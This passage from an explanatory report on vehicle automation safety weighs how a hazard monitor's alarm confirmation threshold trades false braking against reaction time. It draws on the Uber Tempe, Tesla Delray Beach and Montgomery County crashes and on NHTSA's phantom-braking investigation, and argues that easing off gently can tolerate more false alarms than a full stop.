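| 10 | 21 hours | 0.9 s | 26 m | 3.4 s |
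| 20 | 193 hours | 1.9 s | 55 m | 4.4 s |

Requiring 20 alarms in a row makes false alarms about 70 times rarer, but the signal must then start nearly two seconds earlier. The signal must also be steady, and the camera's detections at Delray Beach were unsteady.

Few of the crashes left that much time. At Tempe, there were 1.3 seconds between the start of the rapid label changes and the deadline, enough for a monitor to require ten alarms in a row but not 20. Delray Beach allowed at most 1.4 seconds, and Montgomery County at most a tenth of a second. In San Francisco, the car had already stopped, so it could have taken as long as it needed to confirm the alarm if it had stayed where it was.

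Harder braking leaves more time to confirm a hazard. Volvo's simulated system did not brake until 1.4 seconds before impact, more than a second after the deadline under Uber's braking limits. But every false alarm not ruled out during the wait causes a more violent stop. Uber tried to avoid such stops with action suppression, but its one-second wait began only after the deadline had passed.

### What unexpected braking has cost

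The largest public record of false alarms comes from Tesla's cruise control. In February 2022, NHTSA opened investigation PE22002 into cars slowing suddenly for no apparent reason, a problem drivers call phantom braking. It covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring action from Tesla, and *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2026) gives its reasons.

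NHTSA received 1,182 complaints, and Tesla had 25,731 reports. With other reports added and duplicates removed, the total was 25,900, about one for every 27 cars. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed over one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Many said it happened on sunny days with shadows on the road. NHTSA identified no collisions, injuries or deaths. It found that the braking had not reduced the gap to the vehicle behind enough to cause a collision, and concluded that there was "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers".

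This is good evidence that moderate false braking is usually survivable, but it does not give a false-alarm rate, because NHTSA did not publish how many miles the cars had driven with the system on and most drivers probably never reported an event. Publicity also affected the count, as complaints rose around a recall, the opening of the investigation and related news stories. They later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released two software updates in early 2022 to reduce the problem, but NHTSA does not establish how much of the decline they caused. The agency also notes that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists.

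Some of Tesla's data was consistent with the timing of its mid-2021 change from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This may be because radar had helped the software dismiss shadows that looked like obstacles, but NHTSA does not say so. The investigation covered cruise control and Autopilot, not the separate AEB system.

If all 695,000 cars had used the hypothetical check for an hour a day, it would have produced about 250,000 false alarms daily, nearly ten times the number of reports in the whole investigation. Reports are not the same as events, but an error rate that looks tiny in a laboratory could easily cause more unnecessary braking than the problem that led thousands of drivers to complain.

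A full stop is more dangerous. The two Teslas that stopped in live freeway lanes in October 2025 were involved in fatal crashes, although nobody has established publicly that false alarms made them stop. Uber's crash record also hints at the risk of being hit from behind. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, its test fleet had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car, according to the NTSB. The NTSB doesn't record how many followed unnecessary braking, and some of the cars may have been waiting at traffic lights.

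False alarms can also lead drivers to disable a useful system. Drivers of the 2016 Model S could set collision warnings to early, medium, late or off, and could switch off automatic emergency braking (AEB) for the rest of a trip. NHTSA's 2017 report cites an insurance industry estimate that AEB reduces rear-end crashes by 40%. A monitor that caused enough false braking to make drivers switch AEB off could do more harm than good.

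### Why a milder response can tolerate more alarms

Designers can make false alarms less harmful without making them rarer, by having the car respond more gently. If the driver behind brakes exactly as the car in front does, but 1.5 seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by 1.5 seconds. At 65 mph, a driver following one second behind has a gap of 29 metres.

| Response at 65 mph | Speed lost | Reduction in the gap behind |
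|---|---|---|
| Chime only | None | None |
| Easing off at 1.5 m/s² for two seconds | 7 mph | 4.5 m |
| Typical unexpected Tesla braking (midpoint of NHTSA's range) | 15 mph | 10 m |
| Full stop | 65 mph | 44 m |

The first three responses give the driver behind room to react. A full stop would cause a collision unless that driver braked harder than the car in front or steered away. This simple calculation fits NHTSA's finding that the Tesla braking caused no identified collisions.

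Easing off for two seconds also delays the car's own driver very little. If the alarm is false and the car regains its speed at the same rate, it ends up six metres behind where it would have been, a delay of a fifth of a second. If the alarm is real, the car has slowed to 58 mph and needs about 13 metres less to stop.

A car can slow down gently while it waits to confirm an alarm. Suppose that at Delray Beach a check had fired 3.4 seconds before impact and the software had taken 0.4 seconds to act. If the car had then held 69 mph for one second to confirm the alarm before braking at 7 m/s², it would have hit the trailer at about 21 mph. If it had slowed at 2 m/s² during that second instead, it would have stopped about three metres short. A false alarm would have slowed the car by less than 5 mph.

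The same approach would also suit the Tempe crash, where the software produced contradictory labels for several seconds but no moment clearly justified an emergency stop. It would be less useful in the Montgomery County crash, where even the earliest reported detection came too late for a gentle stage before hard braking.

Even mild braking can cause problems when the alarm is false. The braking in the Tesla investigation was often moderate, but it still produced thousands of complaints. A loss of 15 mph over two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², half the rate assumed here for emergency braking. NHTSA found that drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. If false alarms make this a habit, drivers may also override braking for a real hazard. In the Key Largo crash, the driver's foot on the accelerator had already stopped cruise control from managing the car's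 speed.

Alerts avoid the risk of braking but depend on someone responding to them. The driver in Montgomery County complied with 150 reminders to hold the wheel and still hit the police vehicles. An alert tied to a specific sign of trouble would give a driver more reason to look up than a timed reminder, but only if most such alerts turned out to matter. Easing off starts to reduce the danger before an inattentive driver reacts, and the change in speed may also make the driver look at the road.
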